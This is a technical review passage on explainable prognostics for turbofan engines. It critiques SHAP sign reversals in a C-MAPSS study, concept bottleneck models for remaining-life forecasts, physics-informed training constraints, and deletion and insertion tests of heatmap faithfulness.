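The Istanbul study is a better test because it compares each sensor's average across the three scores with a different measure, the sensor's importance (its average absolute SHAP value). Importance depends on how much weight the model gives a sensor, so the two rankings could easily have disagreed.

The author split the 260 training engines of FD002 into 208 for training and 52 for testing, keeping each engine's whole record in one set. The 52 are not NASA's official test engines, so the errors are not comparable with those in most other papers. After removing six sensors that were constant or too noisy, the author trained a random forest and a gradient-boosting model, which were almost equally accurate. The rank correlation between score and importance was 0.68 for gradient boosting and 0.64 for the random forest.

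Both correlations are statistically significant, but they are based on only 15 sensors. A rough 95% interval for the higher one runs from about 0.25 to 0.88, so the relationship could be anywhere from weak to very close. The author expects a stronger correlation on FD001, which has a single operating condition, and a similar or weaker one on FD004. Existing data are enough to check this.

Sensors 4, 9, 11 and 15 had the best average scores, and all four were among the model's five most important inputs. The fifth was sensor 13, the corrected fan speed, which ranked second in importance despite only moderate scores. Sensor 15, the bypass ratio (the amount of air flowing around the engine's core divided by the amount flowing through it), ranked first. It had high monotonicity and trendability but very low prognosability, and the author writes that SHAP "resolves this ambiguity". SHAP values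 show that the model used sensor 15, but they don't show whether it is a good indicator of wear. Sensor 15 is closely correlated with sensors 7 and 11, so the model might have done as well with one of them. The author accepts that removing sensor 15 would almost certainly shift its importance to those two.

The prognosability scores are odd in another way. On FD002, sensors 9 and 14, the core speeds, score highest and sensor 15 scores very low, whereas Baptista and colleagues found almost the reverse on FD001. Both subsets contain only compressor faults, although the Istanbul paper describes FD002 as having several fault modes. FD002's six flight conditions may be partly responsible for the difference. But the paper's plot for this measure shows the degradation range, which is how far a reading moves over an engine's life. A sensor that ends far above its starting point on some engines and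 far below it on others has a large range and a low prognosability, so mistaking range for prognosability would put the core speeds at the top.

### Which way should the needle move?

According to the Istanbul study, its global plot shows that high readings of sensors 4 and 11 lengthen the predicted life. An engineer can test this claim without knowing about trees or Shapley values, by comparing the signs of the attributions with the direction in which wear moves each sensor's readings.

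Sensor 4 measures the temperature at the outlet of the low-pressure turbine, or exhaust gas temperature. *Modeling Propagation of Gas Path Damage* (Goebel, Qiu and colleagues, 2007) includes an upper limit on this temperature among the margins that define an engine's health, so a hotter exhaust means less margin. Engineers who monitor real engines also look for a hotter exhaust. *Application of predictive maintenance models for aircraft engine reliability and safety enhancement* (Umarov, 2025) cites numerous studies in which a rising exhaust temperature is a strong precursor of problems, including in the compressor. A worn compressor wastes more energy, so the engine burns more fuel for the same thrust and the exhaust gets hotter. High readings should therefore shorten the predicted remaining life, but the study reports the opposite.

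Sensor 11, the static pressure at the compressor outlet, is harder to check. In the FD001 records, where altitude can't affect the readings, it rises as the engines approach failure, as does sensor 4. The FD004 study that merged sensors into seven mixtures fits this, since it put a compressor pressure in the same mixture as the temperatures, with the same sign. The reported direction for sensor 11 is therefore backwards again. An engineer might well expect a worn compressor to deliver less pressure, and would then approve of a model in which high pressure means a long life. A sign check based on that expectation would have missed the error, because the control system also responds to wear by changing the fuel flow.

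The explanation for the most important sensor, bypass ratio, also conflicts with its known behaviour. In the Istanbul study, low bypass ratios shorten the predicted remaining life. But the simulated fault reduces flow through the compressor, so less air should pass through the core and the ratio should rise. The ratio does rise in the FD001 data.

All three signs are reversed, which suggests a common cause. It may be a slip, such as a misread colour scale. The paper gives some reason to suspect this. In discussing a different plot, it reports that predicted life falls fastest when a low bypass ratio coincides with a high static pressure, which is hard to reconcile with high pressure lengthening life. The model could also be wrong about wear, but then it should have forecast badly, and the paper reports strong performance. The remaining possibility is that the operating conditions caused the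 reversal.

### How six flight conditions can reverse a sign

Bolemant and Noethen, in *Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench*, point out that an engine reading reflects the engine's state, its operating conditions and the quirks of the sensor all at once, which makes it hard to tell where a deviation comes from. A small invented example shows what this can do to an attribution. Let $w$ be the amount of wear and $h$ the effect of the flight condition, and suppose that two sensors both rise with wear, one of them half as fast:

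$$T = h + w, \qquad S = h + \tfrac{1}{2}w$$

Suppose too that the true remaining life is $80 - 10w$. A linear model that sees only $T$ and $S$ has to cancel out $h$, which has nothing to do with remaining life. The only way to do so and forecast correctly is

$$f = 80 - 20T + 20S$$

Substituting the two sensors gives $80 - 10w$, so the model's predictions are exact. Yet each unit increase in $S$ lengthens the forecast by 20 cycles, even though $S$ rises with wear, because the model uses $S$ mainly to infer the altitude. An engineer who rejected every model with a reversed sign would reject this one, although no better model exists for these inputs.

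Rescaling the readings within each condition removes $h$. Many formulas then give the same forecasts, and a training method that keeps weights small would settle on 8 cycles per unit for $T$ and 4 for $S$, both with the expected sign. An engineer should therefore run the sign check on rescaled readings, or at least separately for each flight condition, with a reference engine flying in that condition. On raw FD002 readings, a reversed sign may only mean that the model has learned to correct for altitude.

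It isn't clear which case applies to the Istanbul study. According to its description, the author rescaled each reading using the mean and spread of the first 30 cycles. Those cycles normally mix several flight conditions, so this would leave the effect of altitude in the data. The high rank of sensor 13 also suggests this, because in Adeel's FD004 experiment that sensor mattered much less after rescaling within conditions. But the author dropped sensor 1, the fan inlet temperature, because it barely varied. It should vary a great deal across six combinations of altitude, speed and throttle, unless someone had already removed the effect of the conditions.

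In the example, cancellation can reverse the sign of only one of the two sensors, because the forecast still has to fall as wear increases. If sensors 4, 11 and 15 all have reversed signs in a model that forecasts well, the model must be getting the wear signal from other sensors, and an engineer would want to know which ones.

For anyone repeating the check, the steps would be these:

1. Write down the expected direction for each sensor and the reason for it, separately for each type of fault.
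2. Confirm the direction in the run-to-failure records, by correlating the sensor with remaining life within one flight condition.
3. Within the same condition, correlate the sensor's readings with its SHAP values. For sensor 4 the result should be negative.
4. Where the sign is wrong, look for a plotting or labelling error first, then for altitude effects and correlated sensors, and only then consider that the model or the engineer has misunderstood the machine.

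Step 1 needs a separate list for each fault because faults leave different patterns. Goebel and colleagues obtained such patterns by simulating an engine at cruise and changing the flow and efficiency of one component at a time, in small steps. They recorded how core speed, exhaust temperature and the compressor readings responded. They then used sensor data from real commercial engines to estimate the pair of flow and efficiency values that best explained the readings. On a plot of flow against efficiency, engines with the same fault moved in the same direction, and engines with a different fault moved in a different direction. An engineer can therefore check more than one sign per sensor. If a model attributes its prediction to a hot exhaust, for example, the other readings should also fit one of the known faults.

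### One engine where the top sensor disagreed

The Istanbul study also looked at two individual forecasts for engines close to the end of their lives, both of which were below the average. In one, sensor 15 was among the sensors that lowered the forecast. In the other, sensors 11, 4 and 9 lowered it and sensor 15 raised it.

The author interprets the second case in three ways. In the results, the model "correctly relied on other sensors" when sensor 15 gave no strong signal. The discussion first presents the case as a forecast driven by an atypical reading of sensor 15, in which the model might be right for the wrong reasons, and later as a sign of a robust model. The attributions rule out the second interpretation, at least for this engine, since sensor 15 pushed against the final forecast. They fit the other two, but one engine is weak evidence of robustness. A model that gives sensor 15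 too much weight would show the same signs, with a forecast that was low but still too high. Comparing the forecast with the engine's true remaining life would help to distinguish such a model from a robust one.

It would also help to know why the reading was unusual. If the previous few flights in the same condition gave similar values, the engine probably does differ from the others in this respect. If the value jumped on one flight while sensors 7 and 11 followed their usual trends, the sensor is more likely to be faulty, and the technician should test it before doing anything about the engine.

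The global and local signs can also be checked against each other. Suppose high readings of sensor 4 do lengthen the forecast, as the global plot supposedly shows. Sensor 4 shortened the forecast for this worn engine, so its reading must have been low compared with the rest of the data. A cool exhaust would be strange in a worn engine at a fixed altitude, but not if this flight took place in a condition where every engine's exhaust is cooler. The raw reading and the flight condition would show whether the model was responding to wear or altitude.

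### From the whole fleet to one engine

The author turns this approach into a checklist for engineers who certify or maintain engines:

1. Screen the sensors with monotonicity and the other scores.
2. Train the model.
3. Use global SHAP plots to verify that the model relies on the sensors that physics would suggest.
4. Use local SHAP plots to examine high-risk forecasts and unusual cases.
5. Use the findings to build a case for trusting the model, or to identify weaknesses and fix them, perhaps with more training data.

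Starting with the global plot makes sense because an engineer who begins with individual engines cannot tell whether a strange attribution is typical of the model. A global plot also takes little expert time to check, because one engineer can review 15 sensors in an afternoon but not thousands of forecasts.

Step 3 is too weak as written. The Istanbul model passes it because it relies on sensors 4, 11 and 15, which any engineer would expect to matter. But the direction of their effects is wrong, or at least unexplained, and the colours in its global plot already show that direction. The step should check the signs of the effects as well as their ranks, with the flight conditions separated.

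Step 4 needs a different choice of engines. Its example of a high-risk forecast is an engine predicted to fail sooner than expected, where a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary inspection. The dangerous mistake is a long forecast for an engine that is about to fail, which a review of only the short forecasts would miss. A reviewer could start with engines that have many flight hours and a long predicted life, and check which readings lengthen the forecast. For an old engine with a hot exhaust, a positive contribution from sensor 4 would be a good reason to inspect it.

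Step 1 can also undermine step 3. If engineers keep only the sensors with high scores, the model can only rely on those, and the global plot will match their choice whatever the model has learned. Screening out the core speeds on FD001, for example, would make it impossible to find out whether a network can use them. It is safer to remove only readings that are constant or clearly broken, as the Istanbul study did, and to keep the scores for comparison afterwards.

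## Building engineering knowledge into the model

A sign check comes after training, and a model that fails it goes back to the developer. Engineers can also apply their knowledge earlier, by making the model compute its forecast from quantities they already use, such as the condition of the compressor, or by penalising it during training when it contradicts known physics.

### From sensors to components to a forecast

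A concept bottleneck model is a neural network with a middle layer whose values have names. People choose a short list of concepts in advance, the network estimates them from its inputs, and it computes its output from those estimates. Researchers had used the design mainly to classify images, where the concepts for an apple might be "round" and "red". Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied it to remaining useful life. Their concepts are faults in four engine components: the fan, the high-pressure compressor, the high-pressure turbine and the low-pressure turbine. In the basic version, a forecast takes three steps:

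1. A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in a record, processes 500 seconds of flight, with 14 sensor measurements and 4 operating conditions.
2. It produces one activation per component, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the component is to be faulty.
3. A single linear layer turns the four activations into a number of cycles.

Training adjusts all three steps together to reduce

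$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(c,\hat{c})$$

The first term is the mean squared error between the true RUL $y$ and the forecast $\hat{y}$. The second, binary cross-entropy, penalises activations $\hat{c}$ that differ from the true fault labels $c$. For a faulty fan, an activation of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11, and an activation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.1.

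The labels came from N-CMAPSS, whose simulator records how much efficiency and flow each component has lost. A concept switches from 0 to 1 when the worse of the two losses crosses a fixed threshold. The main experiment used four files with one faulty component each, and the researchers trained on 24 engines and tested on 16. They compared four versions of the bottleneck with two ordinary networks:

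| Model | What the final layer receives | Typical error (cycles) | Typical error after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 256 unnamed values | 6.79 | Not possible |
| Ordinary network that also classifies faults | 256 unnamed values | 6.27 | Not possible |
| Boolean bottleneck | Four zeros or ones | 12.50 | 13.59 |
| Fuzzy bottleneck | Four activations between 0 and 1 | 8.08 | 10.87 |
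| Hybrid bottleneck | Four activations and 60 unnamed values | 6.65 | 6.39 |
| Concept embedding model | 16 values for each concept | 6.15 | 5.96 |

The Boolean version did badly because a fault flag doesn't show how far the fault has progressed. If a flag switches on 40 cycles before failure and then never changes, the best single forecast is 20 cycles, and the typical error over that period is 11.5.

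The concept embedding model gets around this by replacing each activation with a list of 16 numbers. From the current sensor window it computes one list for a faulty component, $c_j^{+}$, and another for a healthy one, $c_j^{-}$. It blends them according to the estimated fault probability $\hat{p}_j$:

$$\hat{c}_j = \hat{p}_j\,c_j^{+} + (1-\hat{p}_j)\,c_j^{-}$$

Forest and colleagues conclude that a model can be made interpretable without losing accuracy, and their results support that. The results don't establish that the concept embedding model is more accurate than the fault-classifying network. It did better on 10 of the 16 test engines, but the researchers don't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs. On a second set of engines, some with both turbines failing, its error was slightly higher, at 6.37 cycles against 6.23.

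Concept accuracy was about 96% with single faults but about 84% on the second set, where some engines had two. In most of the double faults, only the concept for the more badly worn turbine switched on, so a technician would have looked for only one of the faults.

### What happens when an expert corrects a concept

Unlike an ordinary network, the bottleneck lets an operator enter the result of an inspection by overwriting a concept, and the final layer then recomputes the forecast. Forest and colleagues propose that an operator inspect a component once its concept's activation passes 0.5. If the inspection confirms the fault, the operator sets the activation to 1 for that cycle and all later ones, because a worn part doesn't recover by itself. For one engine with a failing low-pressure turbine, this shortened a forecast that had been too long, bringing it closer to the engine's actual remaining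 life.

Averaged over the test engines, corrections lowered the error of the concept embedding model by 0.19 cycles, or 3%. The NASA score, which penalizes late forecasts more than early ones, improved by 8%. These gains are modest given that a correction requires an inspection. The corrections were also taken from the simulator's labels instead of an inspector, so no engineer has yet tried the procedure.

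The procedure can also only shorten forecasts. When an inspector opens the engine and finds nothing wrong, the procedure leaves the activation unchanged, although setting it to 0 could lengthen the forecast. If the network misses a fault, no one inspects the engine, so the error is not corrected. An engineer can still use the same mechanism, without waiting for an alarm, to see what the forecast would be if a given component were failing.

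Correcting the activations made the fuzzy bottleneck's forecasts worse. Suppose the network has learned the formula $90 - 85\hat{c}$ for a turbine fault, where the activation $\hat{c}$ climbs gradually as the turbine wears. At an activation of 0.55, it forecasts 43 remaining cycles, close to the true value of 40. When an inspector confirms the fault, the activation becomes 1 and the forecast drops to 5. The correction is accurate, but the network had been using the activation to measure wear rather than to indicate whether the turbine was faulty.

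### Which part is global and which is local

In the fuzzy bottleneck, both views can be read off the final layer, which computes

$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_j w_j\,\hat{c}_j$$

The weights $w_j$ are the same for every engine, so they form the global explanation. A weight of −85 for a turbine fault means that the fault takes 85 cycles off any forecast when its activation is 1. The activations are specific to one engine at one moment, so the products $w_j\hat{c}_j$ form the local explanation. These products add up exactly to the difference between the forecast and $b$, so neither LIME nor SHAP is needed. *Survival Concept-Based Learning Models* (2025) keeps this advantage in survival analysis, the statistics of time until an event. Its final stage can be a Cox model, a standard regression for the risk of failure, whose coefficients show how strongly each concept affects that risk.

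The more accurate versions are somewhat harder to interpret. The concept embedding model has 16 weights per concept, and they multiply values that change with the sensor readings, so no single number describes how much a fan fault shortens the predicted life. An engineer can still add up the 16 products to get the fan's contribution to one forecast. In every version, an opaque network maps sensor readings to concepts, so finding which readings raised the fan's activation requires post-hoc attribution.

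### Concepts that carry more than their names

The fuzzy bottleneck's problem is called leakage, which means that a concept's value contains information about the output that the true concept label doesn't. Forest and colleagues found a clear case when they trained a fuzzy bottleneck with the fan as its only concept. On engines that had only a turbine fault, the fan activation should have stayed at zero, but it climbed steadily to 0.5 as the turbine wore out. A technician watching it would have suspected the wrong component. The rise improved the forecast, and the activation stayed low enough to avoid much of a penalty.

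The researchers report that the hybrid and concept embedding versions did not leak, because their fan activations stayed flat. But both versions forecast a turbine failure accurately when their only named concept was a healthy fan. As the researchers explain, the information had to pass through the hybrid's unnamed values or the embedding model's list of numbers for a healthy fan. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage by comparing everything a concept's representation reveals about the output with what its label reveals. Under that definition, the embedding model leaks too, though its flat activation doesn't show it.

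Studies outside prognostics have found similar problems with leakage. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and got 0.098 for a concept embedding model against 0.052 for a plain bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) suggests that embeddings may be less interpretable than simple concepts because of leakage. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that leakage harms the use of concepts far more than their detection. The fuzzy bottleneck fits this pattern, since its concept accuracy was 93% but correcting its concepts raised its error by 2.8 cycles.

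The best defence of leakage is that the list of concepts is almost never complete. No workshop can name every way an engine wears, and restricting the forecast to the named concepts can make it much worse, as the Boolean version shows. Keeping an extra channel is then reasonable, provided that developers measure how much of the forecast goes through it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests that would carry over to engines:

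- Shuffle the concepts among examples. If the forecasts stay good, the information is coming from somewhere else.
- Replace the estimated concepts with the true ones. If the forecasts get worse, the model was relying on something other than the concepts' meaning.

The correction experiment resembles the second test, and the concept embedding model passed it. But a correction changes only $\hat{p}_j$ and leaves the two lists in place, along with any information they contain about remaining life, so the first test would be more informative. Failing the second test doesn't prove leakage either, because the Boolean version also got worse with corrections, even though zeros and ones can't encode a gradual signal. It got worse possibly because the researchers averaged over each flight. Early in a fault, only some of a flight's windows trigger the flag, so the average roughly tracks wear until a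 correction sets it to 1.

### Freezing the diagnosis before training the forecast

Leakage arises because the remaining-life error can reshape the concepts during training. Henry and colleagues prevent this by training in stages. Their model is a tree of readable rules, with no neural network, and its inputs are 13 sensor averages from the cruise phase of each flight.

At the lowest level, each of ten groups of 27 rules estimates one health value of one component, either its efficiency or its flow capacity, from three sensors. For example, under one rule, if the temperature T30 is high, the pressure P15 is low and the pressure P40 is medium, the compressor's efficiency modifier is −0.00186. The rules are "fuzzy" because a reading can be partly medium and partly high, and each rule counts in proportion to how well the readings match it. The researchers fit these rules to the simulator's true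 health values and then freeze them. Fixed thresholds turn the health values into a damage score from 0 to 1 for each component, and two more levels of rules combine the scores, first by shaft and then into an estimate of remaining life. Only 63 of the 333 parameters are trained on remaining life.

The upper levels build their outputs by adding steps that can't be negative, so more damage can never lengthen a forecast, and full damage on either shaft always gives a forecast of zero cycles. An engineer can read the whole rule base before the model makes any forecasts, which is a global explanation, and then see which rules applied to one flight, which is a local one.

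Freezing the damage scores makes the predictions less accurate. On the engines with several faults, the typical error was 8.07 cycles with frozen scores and 6.78 when the scores could be adjusted to fit remaining life. An engine-by-engine paired comparison gave a larger difference of 2.1 cycles, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.3. Across all fault types, the tree's error was 11.5 cycles, against 8.2 for the nearest comparable network, which has about 32 times as many parameters. One preprocessing step also used the first fifth of each engine's life, whose length is unknown while the engine is still flying.

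To find out which components' health the sensors could reveal, the researchers tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health value. They accepted a combination only if its estimate tracked the true value on other engines and stayed low when only the other shaft was wearing. The high-pressure compressor and the efficiency of the low-pressure turbine passed comfortably, and the remaining turbine values passed narrowly. No combination passed for the fan or the low-pressure compressor.

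When Henry and colleagues held back the file of engines with only a fan fault, the forecast error on that file was 19.6 cycles, against 10 to 13 for the other files. The damage score rose only part of the way, so the forecast stayed near its upper limit while the engines approached failure. Overestimating remaining life in this way is dangerous, though an engineer could at least see that the score had stalled.

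Forest and colleagues reported 95% accuracy for the fan concept, but this need not contradict the tree's result. Only one of their four files contains a fan fault, so a network that never flagged the fan would be right roughly three-quarters of the time or more. Their network also used more of each flight than the cruise averages and only had to distinguish four single faults. The fan may be easier to diagnose at takeoff power, and the tree has no takeoff data.

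### Labels that only a simulator has

The most practical objection to concept models is that both models learned from the simulator's own record of component health, which no airline has. Forest and colleagues reply that training needs only a yes-or-no label, which a workshop can supply when it finds and documents the failed part, and that the model needs no labels once it is in use.

Workshop reports can provide concept labels for the end of an engine's life but not for the cycles before it. A report may establish that the turbine was worn at cycle 900, but not whether it was already worn at cycle 600. A developer could apply the concept penalty only to flights near an inspection and leave the rest unlabelled, but would then have far fewer labelled examples.

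Goglio, Zarouchas and Arias Chao, in *Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Prognostics Using Multimodal Knowledge for RUL Prediction*, start from what an airline does have: sensor records, fleet statistics on when parts failed, and written work orders. They describe an engine's health with a curve that starts at 1 and reaches 0 at failure:

$$h(t) = 1 - b\,t^{\,p}$$

The exponent $p$ is the same for the whole fleet and sets the shape of the wear, while $b$ is specific to each engine and sets how fast it wears. This separates the fleet-wide and individual parts of the explanation. An engine fails when $h = 0$, at $t = b^{-1/p}$, so a Weibull distribution fitted to past failure times also gives a distribution for $b$. The model therefore has a plausible range of lives for an engine before it has any readings from it. An autoencoder then estimates $b$ from the sensor record, without health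 labels.

The team tested two versions on simulated engines from N-CMAPSS, alongside a network trained directly on remaining life. The table gives the average error, in cycles, of forecasts made at four points in the engines' lives:

| Forecast made at cycle | Fixed exponent | Learned exponent | Direct network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 41.2 | 7.7 |
| 15 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
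| 45 | 6.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

The version with the fixed exponent did best on average, but the researchers gave it the exponent in advance, which they call unrealistic. The version that had to learn the shape failed early in a machine's life, when a small error in the health curve greatly changes the estimated life. For an engine that will last 100 cycles, with $p=2$, the true health at cycle 5 is 0.9975, and an estimate of 0.9990 implies a life of 158 cycles. At cycle 80, an error of the same size changes the estimated life by about a tenth of a cycle.

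The design includes uncertainty estimates, but the first results are single numbers without ranges. The team expects ranges to help with the early failures. The rest of the framework is still planned. Language models would extract failure modes and repairs from work orders, and the team would use the industry's standard maintenance analysis to separate failure modes. It would then adapt models from a fleet with plenty of data, such as the Airbus A220, to one with little, such as the A320neo.

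### Forcing the forecast to follow physics

Engineers who cannot name the concepts may still know how wear behaves. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, reviewed 212 studies that use such knowledge. It can enter through the training data, the model's structure or the training objective. A rule built into the structure is a hard constraint that the model cannot break, like the rising damage scores in Henry and colleagues' tree. A penalty in the objective is a soft constraint, which the model can break if doing so improves its fit to the data enough. The reviewed studies consistently reported better accuracy than ordinary models, but the review found too little evidence for some of the other claimed benefits.

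Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules*, show what a forced direction of effect adds. Power modules switch the current in electric cars, and repeated heating eventually detaches their bond wires. The team used test data from the chipmaker Infineon on 24 modules to estimate the fraction of life each had used up. They gave their networks four running totals of past stress, including a damage sum from a fatigue formula, and added a penalty whenever a higher total lowered the estimate:

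$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{i}\left[-\frac{\partial \mu_n}{\partial x_{n,i}}\right]_+^2$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the estimate at cycle $n$, $x_{n,i}$ is one of the totals, and $[\cdot]_+$ keeps only positive values, so a slope in the right direction adds no penalty. For the best network, the average error was 7.7% of a lifetime without the totals, 5.0% with them, and 4.9% with both the totals and the penalty. Nearly all the improvement came from the physical inputs.

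The team did not examine which inputs the network relied on. The modules ran under four constant test conditions, so within each condition every total grows almost in step with the cycle count. The network may therefore rely mostly on a load-adjusted cycle count, which is sound engineering but reveals little about the state of an individual module. Ranking the influence of the totals against that of the measured voltage, which responds to a module's own damage, would help show how much the network depends on cycle count. Separately, the fatigue formula's three coefficients came from all 24 modules, including those held back for testing.

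He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Monotonic Conformer for Remaining Useful Life Prediction of Hydraulic Systems*, start from Archard's wear law, under which worn volume grows with sliding distance and so never shrinks. They penalise the network whenever it ranks two samples in the wrong order of health. On a hydraulic actuator with 12 set levels of internal leakage, the penalty cut the error of a recurrent network by a quarter but barely changed that of their own design, from 0.0269 to 0.0265 on a health scale from 0 to 1. They also mapped the network's internal features, which were tangled without the penalty and formed an orderly path from healthy to failed with it.

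The map is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty trains the network to produce the ordering that the map displays. That ordering comes from the training labels, not from the wear law, so the path would be equally tidy if somebody had labelled the actuator backwards.

*Physics-informed neural network for predicting fatigue life* (2025) uses SHAP on a network trained under physical constraints to predict the life of reactor steels. As in the bushing study, prior knowledge helped to shape the model, so some agreement between the explanations and that knowledge was built in. *A physics-enhanced bidirectional multi-order graph fusion network* (2026) inspects a model's learned curves for two bearings, one with an error nine times as large as the other's. The researchers attribute the worse forecast to curves that agree less with each other. They already knew the errors when they chose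 the bearings, so a harder test would be to predict from the curves alone which bearings the model will get wrong.

*Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) presents a method for training neural networks so that their partial-dependence curves match prior knowledge. The resulting networks were generally more robust on unfamiliar data than two physics-informed alternatives. The study isn't about machinery, but an engineer could use the method to require that the average predicted remaining life falls as exhaust temperature rises. Because this constrains only the average, the engineer would still have to check the curves of individual engines.

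### When the built-in knowledge is wrong

A mistaken belief built into the model affects every forecast, whereas an engineer can discard one after reading an explanation. Suppose an engine's health on the airline team's curve is 0.91 at cycle 30. If wear follows an exponent of 2, the engine will last 100 cycles and has 70 left. With an exponent of 3, it will last 67 and has 37 left. Both exponents could fit the data so far perfectly.

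A constraint based on a true belief can still make forecasts worse if it is applied in the wrong place. In the earlier example of two sensors that both rise with wear and altitude, the perfect forecast was $80 - 20T + 20S$. The sign on $S$ had to be positive to cancel out the altitude, even though $S$ rises with wear. Suppose that wear and altitude vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If an engineer prevents the forecast from rising when either sensor rises, the best linear model is $80 - 5T$, with a typical error of 7.1 cycles instead of zero. Rescaling the readings first would again remove the conflict, but separating wear from flight conditions inside the network is harder. *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling* (2026) tried this and found that the part meant for flight conditions still held some information about wear.

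The best argument for accepting the risk of assuming a form of wear is that failures are scarce. In *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction*, Le and Nguyen (2026) calculate how many run-to-failure records a model needs. If the assumed form is correct, a recurrent network with 5,000 weights needs 93% fewer. If it is wrong, it leaves an error that extra data can't remove, whose size depends on the true form. The error from assuming a straight line is 2.5 times as large for their power-law example, typical of growing cracks, as for their exponential one. With very few failed machines, however, a simple model with the wrong form can predict better than a flexible one, because the flexible model's errors from lack of data are larger.

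The same constraint can therefore help when a model is trained on 10 failed engines and harm it when there are 200. As records accumulate, a developer should retrain the model without the constraint and compare the two versions' errors on engines held out of training. Soft constraints are easier to abandon because a network can give little weight to a misleading damage sum among its inputs, but cannot do the same with a fixed equation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis* describes a bearing model with a switch that lets an expert control the constraint.

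## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

An engineer can reject a heatmap that accurately describes the network behind a forecast, or approve one that doesn't. Researchers therefore test heatmaps by changing the readings or the network and measuring how the forecast or the heatmap responds.

### Three ways to fill a heatmap

A heatmap for 14 sensors over 30 cycles has 420 cells that each need an attribution. LIME and SHAP can supply them, but running SHAP on every cell takes a lot of computation. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used three methods that need less in their October 2026 study of C-MAPSS.

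Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a reference window to the engine's real readings and measures how steeply the forecast changes with each cell along the way. A cell's attribution is its average slope on this path multiplied by the change in its value, so the attributions add up to the difference between the forecasts for the reference window and the real readings.

Occlusion replaces a small patch of the window, such as one sensor over three cycles, with a neutral value and runs the model again. The resulting change in the forecast is the patch's attribution.

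A Transformer, a type of neural network, computes attention weights that set how much information it takes from each cycle. Because it already computes these weights to make a forecast, some researchers plot them as an explanation, although they don't show whether a cycle lengthens or shortens the forecast.

For the invented formula $80-15a-10b-4ab$ and the engine with $a=2$ and $b=1$, integrated gradients gives −34 cycles for temperature and −14 for vibration, the same as SHAP. Occlusion gives −38 and −18, which add up to −56, although the forecast is only 48 cycles below the average engine's. Occlusion counts the 8-cycle effect of the two readings together twice, because removing either reading removes that effect.

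### How the tests work

The deletion test measures whether the cells with the largest attributions really drive the forecast:

1. Rank the cells of an engine's window by the size of their attributions, ignoring the sign.
2. Set the top 5% to zero and run the model again. Do the same for the top 10%, 20% and 40%.
3. Record how far the forecast moves each time, and average over many engines.

The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from a window of zeros and restoring the top-ranked cells first. It measures how far the forecast still is from the original. If the heatmap is faithful, deletion should change the forecast a lot, and insertion should bring it close to the original.

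Three more tests compare one heatmap with another:

- For noise stability, the analyst adds a little random noise to the readings, recomputes the heatmap, and calculates the rank correlation between the old and new attributions.
- For agreement between retrained models, the developer trains the same network again from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, and correlates the two networks' heatmaps for the same engines.
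- For agreement between methods, the analyst explains one forecast of one model in two ways and compares the rankings.

### The October 2026 study

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary models. They trained a convolutional network, a Transformer and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a built-in memory) on FD001 and FD003, with 30-cycle windows and a cap of 125 cycles. The LSTM was the most accurate, with typical errors of 15.5 cycles on FD001 and 13.7 on FD003, compared with 16.1 and 15.9 for the Transformer.

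They then tested the heatmaps on 40 of the FD001 test engines:

| Test on FD001 | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in forecast after deleting the top 20% of cells (cycles) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Remaining gap after inserting the top 20% (cycles) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Rank correlation after adding noise | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Rank correlation between two training seeds | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not measured |

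The researchers trained one LSTM each on FD002 and FD004 and tested 20 engines. Deleting the 20% of cells that integrated gradients ranked highest moved the forecast by 42 cycles on FD002 and 35 on FD004. For occlusion, the forecast moved by 61 and 52 cycles. The researchers write that the ranking "does not reverse". But the two methods nearly tied on FD001, while occlusion clearly led on these two subsets, where the researchers did not measure attention.

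They recommend occlusion or integrated gradients for any report that a maintenance engineer will read. They also recommend including a deletion curve, because a heatmap doesn't explain the forecast if its top cells barely affect it.

### Why the deletion scores are hard to compare

The integrated gradients and occlusion heatmaps explain the LSTM, while the attention heatmaps explain the Transformer. If the Transformer reacts less to missing readings, attention's score would be low even if its heatmaps were perfect. Applying all three methods to the Transformer would have settled this. Dividing each change by the change from blanking the whole window would also help, since it would adjust for how strongly each network reacts.

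The deletion test was also harder on attention. Attention gives one value per cycle, which the researchers copied to all the sensors, so the top 20% of a 420-cell heatmap is six complete cycles. After these are deleted, the network can still see every sensor in the other 24 cycles, and neighbouring cycles hold nearly the same values. With integrated gradients, the same 84 cells could cover almost three whole sensors, and the network would find that loss much harder to make up for. A fairer comparison would add up the other methods' attributions for each cycle and delete the six highest-ranked cycles. The advice not to use attention to pick out a sensor needs no experiment, because the heatmap shows the same value for every sensor in a cycle.

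By contrast, occlusion has an advantage because it is almost the same procedure as the test that scores it. Both set cells to zero and measure how the forecast changes, so occlusion ranks cells by roughly what the test measures. Integrated gradients also used a window of zeros as its reference, so for a linear model it would give each cell the same attribution as occlusion does. This may partly explain the near-tie on FD001.

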